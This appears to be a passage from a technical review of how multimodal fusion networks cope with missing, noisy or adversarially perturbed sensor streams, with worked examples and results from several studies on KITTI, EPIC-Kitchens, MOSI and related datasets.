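*Two kinds of robustness are not the same* (2026) reports results that fit this argument. It tests an eight-channel event detector for tolerance of lost sensors separately from robustness to weak signals. The score is the area under the curve, where 1 is perfect ranking and 0.5 is guessing. With four channels lost, hiding channels during training raised the score from 0.741 to 0.982, and the score on intact data was 1.000 either way. With seven lost, the same training raised the score only from 0.543 to 0.586.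 The one remaining channel probably held too little evidence, although the score would also be low if the network had learned to use that channel badly.

Xia, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Diversity through Bounded Agreement*, seek an intermediate level of overlap between streams. They scale each stream's features to unit length, so the distance between two streams' features for the same example lies between 0 and 2. When that distance exceeds a tolerance τ, they penalise the square of the excess. A separate term keeps each stream's features from bunching together. On CREMA-D, where the task is to recognise emotions from faces and voices, accuracy was 75.6% at τ = 0, where the penalty pushes the features to coincide, 76.5% at τ = 0.125, and 74.6% at τ = 2, where the penalty never applies. On a dataset of human activities, the best and worst settings differed by only a third of a percentage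 point, so the evidence for an intermediate tolerance is suggestive at best.

In another comparison on CREMA-D, a decorrelation method reached 71.1%, compared with 79.4% for bounded agreement. The decorrelation method imitates Barlow Twins, which also rewards corresponding features for agreeing. The comparison therefore does not test the penalty that Fu and colleagues use, and it is not clear evidence against removing redundancy.

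Both comparisons used intact sensor streams. The activity dataset also allows a test of how accuracy changes when a sensor is known to be missing, because Xia and colleagues report accuracy for every combination of its three sensors (a millimetre-wave radar, WiFi signals and RFID tags). The table gives accuracy in percent for one of the two networks they tested.

| Sensors in use | Original training | With bounded agreement |
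|---|---|---|
| All three | 90.45 | 95.00 |
| WiFi and RFID (radar lost) | 74.55 | 80.82 |
| Radar and RFID (WiFi lost) | 89.91 | 90.58 |
| Radar and WiFi (RFID lost) | 91.86 | 94.38 |

Bounded agreement improved accuracy after every sensor loss. It improved accuracy with all three sensors by more than it improved accuracy without WiFi, so losing WiFi lowered accuracy by 4.42 points with bounded agreement and by only 0.54 points without it. Choosing the network with the smaller drop would therefore mean choosing the one that performs worse in every row.

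Xia and colleagues also report better robustness to mismatched image-caption pairs. When 60% of the training pairs were wrong, their method ranked the correct caption first 15.1 percentage points more often on one standard dataset. The test pairs were all correct, so this result shows robustness to errors in the training data, not to a sensor that fails in use.

### Training for evidence that needs every stream

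Networks can easily miss synergistic evidence. According to *Dependency, Compression, and Synergy*, Yu and colleagues found that a fusion model scored about 89% on sarcasm when the streams were redundant, but about 24% when the sarcasm emerged only from their combination. In *SynIB*, Kontras, Gagaleska and colleagues (2026) try to correct this by training a network on each example both intact and with part of one stream scrambled. The network has to predict the label from the intact version and is penalised if it remains confident about the scrambled one, on the reasoning that it must then have been relying on a single stream.

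In information terms, the method tries to increase

H(Y|X̃₁,X₂) − H(Y|X₁,X₂)

where X̃₁ is the scrambled stream. This difference can never exceed I(Y;X₁|X₂), the leave-one-out loss. The network therefore learns to make the most of exactly the information that a known loss would destroy.

The method works as designed. In an artificial dataset, 10% of the examples required an exclusive-or across the two streams. A model trained the ordinary way memorised those examples and scored 50% on new ones, the same as guessing, while one trained with the new method scored 89%. Kontras and colleagues also collected the real test examples that every single-stream model got wrong. On these, the method was more accurate than its best competitor by 7.8 percentage points for sarcasm, 3.6 for humour and 3.0 for hateful memes. On the full test sets, the same version of the method gained 3.8 points for sarcasm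 and 0.3 for memes, but lost 0.9 for humour.

Kontras and colleagues use "robustness" to mean that a network resists a clue in one stream when that clue predicts the label in the training data but not in the test data. When the clue was strong, accuracy fell to chance with ordinary training but stayed near 100% with a version of their method that was given the features to scramble. Both streams are present and genuine during testing, so the result doesn't cover a stream that is known to be missing or one that has been falsified.

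A simple example suggests how the penalty might affect a network that loses a sensor. Suppose a camera and a second sensor each supply a copy of the same bit, and training sometimes replaces one copy with a coin flip. When the copies differ, only the penalty applies, so an ideal network learns to give both answers equal probability. When they agree, it favours the answer they agree on. If the camera later breaks and outputs coin flips, the copies agree in half the frames and the network guesses in the rest, so it is right 75% of the time. If the camera were known to have failed, a rule that used only the second sensor would be right every time. If nobody knows which sensor has failed and both are equally likely to have done so, no rule can do better than 75%. The training would therefore keep the network from relying fully on the working sensor when the failed one is known, but the network's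 uncertainty would be appropriate when the fault is unidentified.

Learning synergy can also conflict with checking streams against each other. Kontras and colleagues made a dataset of ironic clips by replacing the sound in some emotional recordings with sound that expressed a contradictory emotion. The network had to label those clips "ironic", and the new method detected irony better than its competitors. But a system that treats contradictions as a sign of tampering would raise an alarm at the same mismatch. An attacker who replaced the sound in an ordinary clip in the same way would produce what this network has learned to label "ironic", and nothing in the two streams could reveal the attack.

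### Two kinds of training that nobody seems to have tried

*Dependency, Compression, and Synergy* places many training methods in one formula, which rewards a network separately for each type of information in its features Z₁ and Z₂ and charges it for the amount it keeps:

β_R R + β_U₁ U₁ + β_U₂ U₂ + β_S S − α₁ I(X₁;Z₁) − α₂ I(X₂;Z₂)

The survey lists four regions of this formula that are empty among the 170 recent works it covers. Two of them, redundancy-maximising training (β_R much larger than the other rewards) and synergy-averse training (β_S negative), concern sensors that fail. The survey presents this as a count of the papers it screened and does not claim that no such method exists. It also excludes methods that have no explicit information term or substitute for one, so the count may omit training that hides streams at random, which also aims to protect against a missing stream.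 *Robult* comes close to the redundancy-maximising region because it rewards shared features, but the survey places it nearer to methods that favour unique information.

Rewarding redundancy is meant to reduce the information lost when a stream fails, but it can do this without leaving the system any better informed. Suppose the camera measures bits W and A, the LiDAR measures W and B, and the target is all three bits, but each encoder can keep only one. If both keep W, the features carry 1 bit about the target, and 1 bit remains after either sensor fails. If the camera keeps A and the LiDAR keeps B, the features carry 2 bits, and again 1 bit remains after a failure. Rewarding redundancy reduces the leave-one-out loss from 1 bit to 0 here only because the features carry one bit less while both sensors work.

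The sacrifice may still be worthwhile. If W is whether a pedestrian is in the road, and A and B are the colour of her coat and her exact height, the car should preserve W even at the expense of A and B. Two copies of W would also let the system detect a falsified stream. But a training method that counts only bits does not account for W's greater importance. And if the streams share no information, as in the exclusive-or of two bits, the method has no redundancy to reward.

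Avoiding synergy is justified in fewer cases. A system that can identify a missing sensor can switch to another rule, so it does not need to ignore joint evidence while every sensor works. Suppressing synergy also does not turn it into redundancy, as the survey acknowledges. In the exclusive-or example, a network that did not combine the streams would be right only half the time, even on perfect data.

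Avoiding synergy makes more sense for an unnoticed fault that damages only the relation between two streams. Suppose a camera and a LiDAR each provide the same rough answer, which is right in 90% of frames, and matching pixels to laser points gives the exact answer. If a knock shifts the LiDAR's mounting, the matched answer might become no better than a coin flip while both rough answers stay as accurate as before. The accuracy of a network that relied on matching would fall from 100% to 50%, while a network that had learned to avoid matching would stay at 90%. The second network would be 10 percentage points less accurate than the first whenever the sensors were properly aligned.

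## Small perturbations that leave evidence in the attacked stream

An attacker who can change a stream only slightly may be unable to remove the evidence in it. Suppose a camera scores +5 when a pedestrian is present and −5 when the road is empty, and an attacker can move the score by at most ε. If ε is 4, the score lies between +1 and +9 with a pedestrian and between −9 and −1 without one, so its sign is still right in every frame. If ε is 6, the ranges are −1 to +11 and −11 to +1. Because they overlap, the attacker can make the score 0 in every frame, which leaves no evidence of whether a pedestrian is present. This becomes possible once ε reaches 5, half the distance between the two original scores.

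In the two-bit task, where each stream carries one bit, losing the camera lowers the best possible accuracy to 50%. If the camera outputs its bit as +5 or −5 and an attacker can shift that score by up to 4, accuracy can still reach 100%. If the attacker can shift it by up to 6, the best possible accuracy is 50%, the same as losing the camera. It can't fall further, because a fusion rule designed with knowledge of which stream is exposed can ignore that stream.

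Limiting the size of the perturbation also makes two redundant streams more useful. Suppose the camera and the LiDAR each score +5 when a pedestrian is present and −5 when not. If an attacker can change either one of the scores without limit, no rule can guarantee more than 50% accuracy, as with two copies of a bit. But if the attacker can change only one score, and by at most 6, the sum is at least 10 − 6 = 4 with a pedestrian and at most −4 without. The sign of the sum is therefore correct in every frame, whichever score the attacker changes. This works for any limit below 10.

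Real scores are scattered over many values. *Lower Bounds on Adversarial Robustness from Optimal Transport* (Bhagoji, 2019) derives the lowest error any classifier could reach for two classes with arbitrary distributions, and *Classifier-independent Lower-Bounds for Adversarial Robustness* (Dohmatob, 2020) shows that a matching algorithm can find the best attack. The algorithm pairs frames from opposite classes that the attacker could make identical, using each frame at most once. No rule can be right about both frames in a pair, so the largest possible number of pairs determines the highest accuracy any rule can reach.

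Suppose eight equally likely frames have scores of 1, 3, 6 and 9 for pedestrians and −1, −3, −6 and −9 for empty roads. If ε is 2.5, the attacker can make any two scores at most 5 apart look identical. He can pair 1 with −3 and 3 with −1, but the other four frames are too far from the opposite class to be paired. Any classifier gets at least one frame in each pair wrong, so accuracy under attack can't exceed 75%. Classifying frames by the sign of the score achieves this. *Lower Bounds on Adversarial Robustness for Multiclass Classification with General Loss Functions* (2025) extends this kind of limit to more than two classes.

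### Evidence that is present but does not survive

Mutual information does not reveal how much of a stream's evidence a perturbation can remove. A camera that scores +500 or −500 supplies 1 bit, the same as one that scores +5 or −5, but a change of 6 would make no difference to it. The leave-one-out loss I(Y;X₁|X₂) has the same limitation. The part of it that survives every allowed perturbation is

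min over allowed δ of I(Y; X₁ + δ | X₂)

where the attacker may choose δ with full knowledge of the scene. In the two-bit task, this is the full 1 bit when ε is 4 and zero when ε is 6.

*Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* (2019) makes a similar distinction for the features a classifier uses. A feature is useful if it correlates with the right label, and robustly useful if it still does under the worst allowed perturbation. A useful but non-robust feature helps on clean data, but an attacker can reverse its correlation with the label.

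A whole stream can consist of such features. Suppose a system detects pedestrians with a LiDAR that is right in 90% of frames and a camera that has 10,000 pixels. Each pixel's value averages +0.03 when a pedestrian is present and −0.03 otherwise, with independent noise that has a standard deviation of 1. The sign of a single pixel is right about 51% of the time. Averaging all 10,000 pixels reduces the noise to 0.01, so the average's expected value is three standard deviations from zero and its sign is right in 99.9% of frames. Adding the camera therefore raises clean accuracy from 90% to 99.9%.

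An attacker who can change each pixel by 0.03 can cancel that difference, so that the image is the same random noise with or without a pedestrian. Fusion can then be right in at most 90% of frames, the same as the LiDAR alone. The camera therefore adds almost ten percentage points to clean accuracy but does not improve worst-case accuracy. An attacker who can change each pixel by 0.06 can make the image evidence favor the wrong answer. The fusion rule that was best on clean data would then be right in only 0.4% of frames, while a rule that ignored the camera would still be right in 90%.

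The lecture notes *Kernels, Data & Physics* (2023) describe a similar example from *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy* (2018). The 2018 paper also found the pattern in trained networks. Networks trained ordinarily gave weight even to pixels barely correlated with the label, while those trained adversarially (on attacked examples) kept only a few strongly correlated ones. Giving an ordinary network more of the weak features raised its clean accuracy and lowered its robustness. *Useful nonrobust features are ubiquitous in biomedical images* (2026) reports that such features are also abundant in medical images. If adding a sensor improves clean accuracy, that is therefore poor evidence that the sensor will help under attack.

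### How large a change a fused classifier withstands

The ceilings above apply to every possible rule. Yang, Wei and colleagues (2024), in *Quantifying and Enhancing Multi-modal Robustness with Modality Preference*, derive a guarantee for one particular trained network. In their design, each stream has its own encoder, and a linear classifier adds up the evidence for each class. On an input that the network classifies correctly, the lead of the right class over its closest rival is

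c₁ζ₁ + c₂ζ₂ + β

Here ζ₁ and ζ₂ are the single-stream margins, which measure how far each stream's features lie from the boundary between the two classes. A negative margin means the features lie on the rival class's side. The integration factors c₁ and c₂ weight these margins in the final score. The bias difference β is the advantage one class has over the other regardless of the input.

To change the answer, an attacker has to reduce the lead to zero. Let τ₁ be the most that the first margin can change per unit of change in the first stream (its Lipschitz constant). A perturbation of size r in that stream then reduces the lead by at most c₁τ₁r, so the network withstands any perturbation smaller than

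(c₁ζ₁ + c₂ζ₂ + β) / (c₁τ₁)

If the attacker can change both streams, the denominator becomes √((c₁τ₁)² + (c₂τ₂)²), where the size of the attack is the square root of the summed squares of the two changes. These are lower bounds, so a larger perturbation may also fail, and they do not show whether a different network could do better.

The formula shows how a preference for one stream can weaken the whole network. Suppose audio has a margin of 3 and a Lipschitz constant of 2, video has a margin of 2 and a constant of 1, and β is zero. The table gives the size of change that the bound guarantees the network will withstand.

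| Network | Audio attacked | Video attacked | Both attacked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prefers audio (factors 4 and 1) | 1.75 | 14 | 1.74 |
| Equal factors (2 and 2) | 2.5 | 5 | 2.24 |
| Equal factors, video margin raised to 3 | 3 | 6 | 2.68 |

The network that weights audio more heavily has the largest lead, 14 compared with 10 and 12, but it withstands the smallest change. If its audio factor kept growing, the guarantee would approach 3/2, the same as for audio alone.

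Yang and colleagues give two reasons why training tends to produce such networks. Once one stream is good enough, the network learns little from the other, whose margin stays small. The network also gives the preferred stream a larger factor, which amplifies any disturbance in it. A stream becomes preferred because it is accurate on clean data, so it may well be the fragile one.

Yang and colleagues' experiments on Kinetics-Sounds, a set of video clips with sound, fit this account. An ordinary network classified 64.3% of clean clips correctly. An attack on the video lowered its accuracy only to 61.6%, still higher than with no video, but an attack of the same size on the audio lowered it to 11.0%. They then trained a network to enlarge the weaker stream's margin, and adjusted the weights afterwards to raise a version of the bound. Accuracy rose to 32.7% under the audio attack and to 75.8%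 on clean clips. But on UCF101, where the streams are colour images and optical flow, accuracy under an attack on both streams rose only from 43.1% to 43.3%.

Gong, Gao and colleagues (2025), in *Multimodal Negative Learning*, extend the bound to late fusion, replacing the integration factors with the weights given to the streams' predictions. Their training method uses the stronger stream to guide which answers the weaker one rules out, without forcing it to match the stronger stream's choice. This is meant to widen the weaker stream's margin while preserving its unique information.

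Gong and colleagues conclude that larger margins make the system more robust, but this follows only if the Lipschitz constants stay the same. Multiplying every score by ten multiplies both the margins and the constants by ten, so the bound does not change. Their derivation also keeps the weights fixed under perturbation, whereas some of the systems they train recalculate the weights for each input, so an attacker can manipulate those too. They tested the method with random noise, so their results show average accuracy, not the worst case that the bound describes. Zhang and Zhang (2026), in *SAGG*, derive another guarantee from margins and Lipschitz constants, and also test it with noise and missing streams.

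### Equal changes, unequal damage

Whether audio or video is more vulnerable seems to depend on the trained network more than on the type of sensor. In *On Adversarial Robustness of Large-scale Audio Visual Learning*, Li, Qu and colleagues (2022) also attacked a network trained on Kinetics-Sounds, with the same numerical limit for both streams. Attacking the video reduced accuracy from 86.5% to 6.6%, while attacking the audio reduced it only to 85.6%. In both studies, the attack worked on the stream that the network mainly relied on, which was video here and audio in the network trained by Yang and colleagues.

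It is also unclear what "equal" should mean, because changes of 0.1 in a sound spectrum and in a picture are in different units. In *Vulnerability-Aware Robust Multimodal Adversarial Training*, Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2025) set the limit for each stream as a fraction of the size of its encoded features. They estimate a stream's vulnerability by multiplying the size of its features by the size of the loss gradient with respect to them. This approximates how much the loss would rise if the attacker changed that stream by a given fraction.

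An attacker can use this estimate to put more of the perturbation budget into the weaker streams, so a defence that protects every stream equally leaves those streams exposed. Zhang and colleagues tested this on an adversarially trained network that judges sentiment from text, video and sound. Its accuracy was 61.7% when the attack treated the streams alike and 53.6% when it favoured the weaker ones. Penalising large gradients during training raised these figures to 65.6% and 58.2%.

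These attacks changed the encoded features, which a person tampering with a camera cannot do directly. A network's robustness to feature attacks can differ greatly from its robustness to input attacks. When Zhang and colleagues penalised the size of the features as well as the gradients, the network's accuracy was 72.8% under feature attacks, higher than with the gradient penalty alone, but only 2.8% under input attacks. The network trained with the gradient penalty alone scored 53.7% under input attacks.

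### When a single-stream attack breaks the fused answer

Fusion can make an attack easier. Li and colleagues prove that, for at least one sample, perturbing one stream changes the fused prediction even though the perturbation is too small to change the prediction made from that stream alone.

The proof covers a two-class network that adds an audio score to a video score and classifies by the sign of the sum. Suppose the right answer is negative, the audio score is −3, and the video score is wrongly +2. The sum is −1, so the network is right. To change the answer from audio alone, an attacker would have to raise the audio score from −3 to 0. Because the score changes continuously with the perturbation, it passes through −1 first, where audio alone would still be right but the sum is +1 and the network is wrong. If the wrong video score had been larger in size than the correct audio score,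 the network would have failed without any attack, and the proof includes this case too.

The proof assumes a sample on which the streams disagree, so it does not apply to streams that are perfect copies, which never disagree on clean data. It also assumes that the fused network adds the same scores that each stream would use alone, which joint training may not produce.

One such sample is enough to prove the theorem, so the theorem doesn't show how common these samples are. If the video had scored −2 instead of +2, raising the audio score to 0 would have left the sum at −2. The attacker would have needed to add more than 5 to the audio score, so fusion would have made the attack harder. If each stream is right in 90% of frames, independently of the other, the video contradicts a correct audio stream in 9% of frames and supports it in 81%.

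The theorem shows that fusion does not always help, but it did help against an attack on the audio in Li and colleagues' own tests on AudioSet, a large collection of labelled video clips. Under that attack, the fused network had a mean average precision of 0.310, compared with 0.183 for an audio-only network.

### Certificates

A certificate guarantees that no change within a stated limit can alter the model's answer to a particular input. *MMCert* (Wang, Fu and colleagues, 2024) sets a separate limit for each stream, counted in changed elements such as pixels or frames. It classifies many small random samples of the input and takes a vote, which a few altered elements can rarely change. In an emotion recognition test, it certified correct answers for more than 40% of clips when an attacker could alter 8 video frames and 8 audio frames, but for none when the limit was 10 of each. A clip without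 a certificate may still be safe, and a certificate for 8 frames does not cover an attacker who replaces the whole stream.

Certifying two streams separately does not guarantee robustness when both are attacked together. The rule that adds two scores of +5 withstands a change of 9 to either score, but not to both. Delattre, Wu and colleagues therefore certify against combined changes to words and images within a joint budget in *Certified Robustness under Heterogeneous Perturbations via Hybrid Randomized Smoothing* (2026). They tested the method on memes whose text and picture are harmless separately but hateful together. A defence modelled on MMCert could not certify any of these memes, because its small random samples of text and picture no longer conveyed the combined meaning.

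## Measured ceilings and the shortfall of trained networks

Redundant streams let a fusion rule survive the corruption of one of them, but ordinary training gives a network no reason to choose such a rule. Suppose k sensors all measure the same distance without error, and a network outputs a weighted sum of their readings:

output = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + w_k x_k, where the weights add up to 1

Any weights that add up to 1 give the right distance on clean data. If an attacker adds e metres to sensor i's reading, the output shifts by wᵢe. With three sensors and e = 30, weights of 0.8, 0.1 and 0.1 produce an error of 24 metres if the attacker picks the most heavily weighted sensor. Equal weights produce an error of 10 metres whichever sensor the attacker picks. Equal weights minimise the worst-case error, because the largest of k weights that add up to 1 must be at least 1/k.

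With equal weights the error is e/k, which still has no limit because the attacker can make e as large as he likes. The median of three readings limits the error. If one reading is false, the median still lies between the two clean ones, so it is exactly right with perfect sensors and off by at most 10 centimetres with sensors accurate to 10 centimetres. But on identical clean readings the median and every weighted average give the same output, so training only on such data does not favour the median over a weighted average.

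The effect of dividing by k also appears in trained networks. The *Supplementary Materials* to Yang, Lin and colleagues' study of single-source attacks describe a network that classifies the action in each of several video frames separately and averages the results. When one frame was attacked, accuracy was 46.9% with two frames, 62.0% with three, 66.7% with four and 67.0% with five. Averaging four clean frames gave 74.0%. Because frames from one clip are nearly identical, a rule that discarded the attacked frame out of five could have kept accuracy at about 74%, seven points higher than averaging all five.

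The same comparison works for any set of streams. The leave-one-out baseline, a model trained and tested without the attacked stream, splits the damage into two parts:

evidence loss = clean accuracy − leave-one-out baseline

shortfall = leave-one-out baseline − accuracy under attack

If the stream had disappeared altogether, no training could avoid the evidence loss, except for any part of it that was an error in the estimate. Better training or a better fusion rule might remove the shortfall. In the five-frame test, the evidence loss was about zero, so all seven points were shortfall.

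### Dividing the weight between unlike sensors

Equal weights stop being the best choice once the sensors also carry unique information. In the linear model of Kim and Ghosh, the target is

y = β₁z₁ + β₂z₂ + β₃z₃

where z₁ comes only from the camera, z₂ only from the LiDAR and z₃ from both. The network can split β₃ into g₁ for the camera's copy and g₂ for the LiDAR's. If independent noise with variance σ² then disturbs every value from one sensor, the expected squared error is σ²(β₁² + g₁²) for a noisy camera and σ²(β₂² + g₂²) for a noisy LiDAR.

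With β₁ = 1, β₂ = 3, β₃ = 4 and σ = 1, the errors are as follows:

| Weight on camera's copy, LiDAR's copy | Error with noisy camera | Error with noisy LiDAR |
|---|---|---|
| 0, 4 | 1 | 25 |
| 2, 2 | 5 | 13 |
| 3, 1 | 10 | 10 |
| 4, 0 | 17 | 9 |

The best split against the worse of the two faults is 3 and 1. Kim and Ghosh derive it in general:

g₁ = (β₃/2) × (1 + (β₂² − β₁²)/β₃²)

If the formula gives a value below 0 or above β₃, all the weight should go on one copy. The LiDAR's unique information already makes its faults more damaging here, so the network should rely on it less for the information the camera also has.

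As long as the weights on the unique information stay fixed, the error cannot fall below 1 with a noisy camera or 9 with a noisy LiDAR. Given which sensor is noisy, a rule could reach both minimums by switching to the clean sensor's copy of z₃, but no fixed split between the two copies can reach both. Training with noise on both sensors at once minimises g₁² + g₂², which leads to the even split, with a worst-case error of 13, rather than the best fixed split.

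Kim and Ghosh found a similar pattern in a real detector that locates cars in three dimensions from camera and LiDAR data, using KITTI, a collection of street scenes recorded from a moving car. On easy scenes the detector's average precision was 76.4 with clean data and 47.4 with strong random noise in one sensor, counting whichever sensor's noise lowered the score more. Training with noise in both sensors at once raised the noisy score to 61.5. Training with noise in one sensor at a time, and learning from the worse case, raised it to 71.7 and left the clean score at 76.3. The sensors and the noise were the same in every test, so at least 24 of the 29 points lost came from the way the network had learned to use its inputs. Replacing the layer that averaged the two sensors' features with one that learned how to mix them recovered about half as many points without any noisy training data.

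The improvement had a price in harder scenes. On scenes of moderate difficulty, one-sensor noise training lowered the clean score from 72.7 to 67.1.

### Attacks on one of three streams

In *Defending Multimodal Fusion Models against Single-Source Adversaries*, Yang and colleagues replaced the noise with deliberate attacks and measured the leave-one-out baseline for each attacked stream. They used three tasks with three streams each:

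- On KITTI, a network draws boxes around cars, pedestrians and cyclists. Its inputs are a colour image, a depth map from the LiDAR and another depth map computed from a stereo pair of camera images.
- On EPIC-Kitchens, a collection of almost 40,000 clips filmed from the wearer's point of view, a network names the action as a verb and a noun. Its inputs are video frames, motion between frames (optical flow) and sound.
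- On MOSI, which consists of film reviews, a network judges whether the speaker's opinion is positive or negative from video, sound and text.

For every stream except text, the attack took ten small steps, each in a direction that raised the network's loss, and kept the total change within a limit. The limit was 16/256 of the input range on KITTI and 8/256 for the images in the other two tasks. For text, the attacker could replace one word per sentence. The attacker had full access to the network, including any defence.

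Plain fusion here joins the features of the three streams and passes them to the final layers. The robust version adds a small "odd-one-out" network that compares the features and outputs four probabilities, one for each stream being false and one for all three being clean. It also has four parallel fusion layers. Three each leave out a different stream, and the fourth uses all three. The system adds up the layers' outputs, weighted by the four probabilities, so a stream that looks false contributes little. Yang and colleagues trained the odd-one-out network and the fusion layers on attacked examples but did not change the networks that extract each stream's features.

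The scores are average precision for cars at medium difficulty and percentage accuracy for the other tasks.

| Task and attacked stream | Clean, plain fusion | Leave-one-out baseline | Plain fusion, attacked | Robust fusion, attacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| KITTI cars, camera | 93.5 | 90.4 | 14.3 | 85.1 |
| KITTI cars, LiDAR | 93.5 | 93.2 | 1.6 | 87.8 |
| KITTI cars, stereo depth | 93.5 | 92.8 | 3.6 | 89.8 |
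| EPIC-Kitchens actions, video | 30.2 | 21.9 | 0.0 | 16.8 |
| EPIC-Kitchens actions, motion | 30.2 | 23.8 | 0.0 | 22.1 |
| EPIC-Kitchens actions, sound | 30.2 | 25.6 | 0.0 | 22.1 |
| MOSI opinions, sound | 79.8 | 78.6 | 56.9 | 73.2 |
| MOSI opinions, video | 79.8 | 73.4 | 51.2 | 69.9 |
| MOSI opinions, text | 79.8 | 69.8 | 39.5 | 66.1 |

When the attacker changed the camera image on KITTI, plain fusion lost 79.2 points. Only 3.1 of those points were evidence loss, because the two depth maps alone supported a score of 90.4. The other 76.1 were shortfall. Robust fusion reduced the shortfall to 5.3 points, and its shortfall was between 1.7 and 5.5 points in all nine rows.

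The evidence loss is much larger in the kitchen clips. Without the video frames, the best attainable score was 21.9, so 8.3 of the 30.2 points depended on them. Robust fusion scored 5.1 points below the baseline. This gap is similar in points to the one on cars, but it is nearly a quarter of the attainable score.

When the attacker changed one word per sentence in the film reviews, plain fusion was right in 39.5% of cases, worse than the 50% expected from guessing. The changed word often made the network predict the opposite of the speaker's opinion, rather than just hiding that opinion, even though two clean streams were still available.

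Plain fusion also failed against an attacker who knew much less. In another test on the kitchen clips, Yang and colleagues computed each perturbation against a network that used only the attacked stream, then applied it to the fused network's input. This attacker did not know how the fused network combined its inputs or what the other two streams contained. Accuracy still fell from 30.2% to between 0.1% and 0.4%.

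On clean data, the robust network scored lower than plain fusion on cars, at 90.6 compared with 93.5. When Yang and colleagues repeated the comparison on three splits of the validation data, the robust network averaged 91.3 and plain fusion 92.8, a gap smaller than the variation between splits. On the other two tasks, the robust network did slightly better than plain fusion on clean data.

The KITTI results may overstate how well a real car would cope. The stereo depth map comes from camera images, but the attack changed only the colour image. Tampering with the camera would probably corrupt both the colour image and the depth map, which are two of the three streams.

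### Finding the inconsistent stream

The robust network depends on identifying which stream to leave out. Yang and colleagues tested this by replacing the odd-one-out network's output with random guesses. Accuracy on attacked kitchen clips fell to 0.0% for every stream, and on cars the score fell to between 1.1 and 17.9. The specialised fusion layers therefore helped little without a signal to choose between them.

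That signal was more reliable where the streams overlapped more. The table lists the clean-data scores of networks that used one stream or all three, and how often the odd-one-out network answered correctly (chance is 25%).

| Task | One stream alone | All three streams | Right stream found under attack | Clean input recognised |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| KITTI cars | 87.0 to 92.9 | 93.5 | 93.5% to 98.2% | 96.2% |
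| MOSI opinions | 59.3 to 75.2 | 79.8 | 86.4% to 95.3% | 94.8% |
| EPIC-Kitchens actions | 12.1 to 19.0 | 30.2 | 73.4% to 88.6% | 66.8% |

On KITTI, each stream could find most of the cars on its own, so a stream with false data contradicted two others that agreed. In the kitchen clips, the best single stream reached less than two-thirds of the combined score. Yang and colleagues point out that if motion and sound have little in common in a clip, neither provides much evidence that the picture is wrong.

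On the film reviews, the network was least reliable when the text was false. Text was the most informative stream, so the other two provided less evidence for detecting the error. The stream whose loss does the most damage may therefore also be the hardest to check.

A comparison of three datasets cannot prove that overlap caused the difference, since the networks and the attacks also differed. The odd-one-out network might also recognise an attack from unusual features in one stream, without comparing that stream with the others. Yang and colleagues tested it with only the predictions of each stream's own network, which can carry fewer such clues. The detection rate fell from 73–89% to 41–55% on attacked kitchen clips, and from 94–98% to 87–94% on KITTI. Yang and colleagues suggest that the fuller features contain useful context. That context could be evidence about the scene, traces of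 the perturbation or both.

Even on clean kitchen clips, the network wrongly flagged a stream as faulty about a third of the time. Overall accuracy did not fall, probably because the network still had two clean streams after wrongly leaving one out.

### Why the baseline is only an estimate

Yang and colleagues call the leave-one-out baseline an empirical "upper bound", but some of their results exceed it. For cyclists on KITTI with the LiDAR attacked, robust fusion scored 85.8 and the baseline 85.3. The same network scored only 85.4 on clean data. Its clean score for cyclists had a standard deviation of 4.5 points across three validation splits, so the half-point lead over the baseline is well within that variation.

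Robust fusion exceeded the baseline by more when the attacker computed the perturbation against a single-stream network. On kitchen clips, it reached 24.5% with the video attacked (baseline 21.9%), 25.6% with the motion stream attacked (baseline 23.8%), and 27.1% with the sound attacked (baseline 25.6%).

The baseline is likely to underestimate the ceiling for two reasons. First, it has no access to the attacked stream, but a small perturbation can leave usable evidence there, so a robust network that extracts some of that evidence can beat the baseline. Second, the baseline is only one trained network, and another trained on the same two streams might do better.

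If an attacker can rewrite the whole stream, the baseline may instead be too high, because it comes from a network designed around the right two streams, while a system with an unidentified corruption must first work out which stream is false. The baseline is therefore most directly an estimate of the ceiling under known loss. It is a useful reference for the other two kinds of corruption, but a shortfall of one or two points could easily result from error in the estimate.

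### Networks tested without a stream they trained with

When a stream is known to be missing, a network does not have to work out which stream is false, yet trained networks still fall short. In *Do More Modalities Always Help?*, Sui, Tan and colleagues (2026) trained nine network designs on text and images for each of three tasks, then tested them with every image missing. The tasks were detecting hateful memes, classifying chest X-rays accompanied by text, and deciding whether a picture supports a sentence (the SNLI-VE dataset). For comparison, they trained the same designs on text alone.

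In all 27 combinations, the network trained on text and images but tested without images did worse on average than the network trained on text alone. The network trained and tested on both did best in 26 combinations and tied with the text-only network in the other. Some of the gaps are too small to be meaningful. For example, one design scored 68.99 on memes after text-only training and 68.96 when trained on both and tested without images, a difference far smaller than the variation between runs.

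The text-only network is the leave-one-out baseline, so the same subtraction separates the two losses. The scores below are F1 scores, from 0 to 100. A cross-attention network lets each stream's features select relevant features from the other, while a concatenation network joins the two sets of features. CLIP is a pair of encoders, one for text and one for images, trained to give similar features to matching texts and images.

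| Network and task | Both streams | Text-only network | Image removed | Evidence loss | Shortfall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Concatenation, X-rays | 86.41 | 81.94 | 80.70 | 4.47 | 1.24 |
| Cross-attention, memes | 68.82 | 68.41 | 57.63 | 0.41 | 10.78 |
| Cross-attention, SNLI-VE | 86.64 | 81.85 | 66.35 | 4.79 | 15.50 |
| CLIP features joined, SNLI-VE | 78.05 | 78.01 | 72.77 | 0.04 | 5.24 |

In the last row, the image improved the score by only 0.04 points while it was available, but removing it lowered the score by more than five points, even though the text contained the evidence for those points. Across all 27 combinations, removing the image lowered the score by an average of 4.74 points, of which about 1.4 were evidence loss and 3.3 were shortfall.

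A text-only score of 81.85 on SNLI-VE suggests that many answers can be guessed from the wording, since a sentence alone should not reveal whether an unseen picture supports it. Sui and colleagues acknowledge this concern and report that the same degradation appears on datasets without such clues. Even so, the overlap between text and image in SNLI-VE partly reflects how people wrote the sentences.

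Training on examples with and without images confirms that most of the shortfall was avoidable. For the cross-attention network on SNLI-VE, it raised the score without images by 13.57 points, against a shortfall of 15.50, but lowered the score with both streams by 0.94 points. In principle, this drop is also avoidable.

Sui and colleagues also propose a correction for trained networks. They rotate the main input directions of a layer towards those of the same layer in a text-only network. Editing one cross-attention layer this way raised the SNLI-VE score without images from 66.35 to 74.41 and lowered the score with both streams by only 0.11. The same edit had almost no effect on BLIP-2, a larger vision-language model, where the dependence on images may be spread over many layers.

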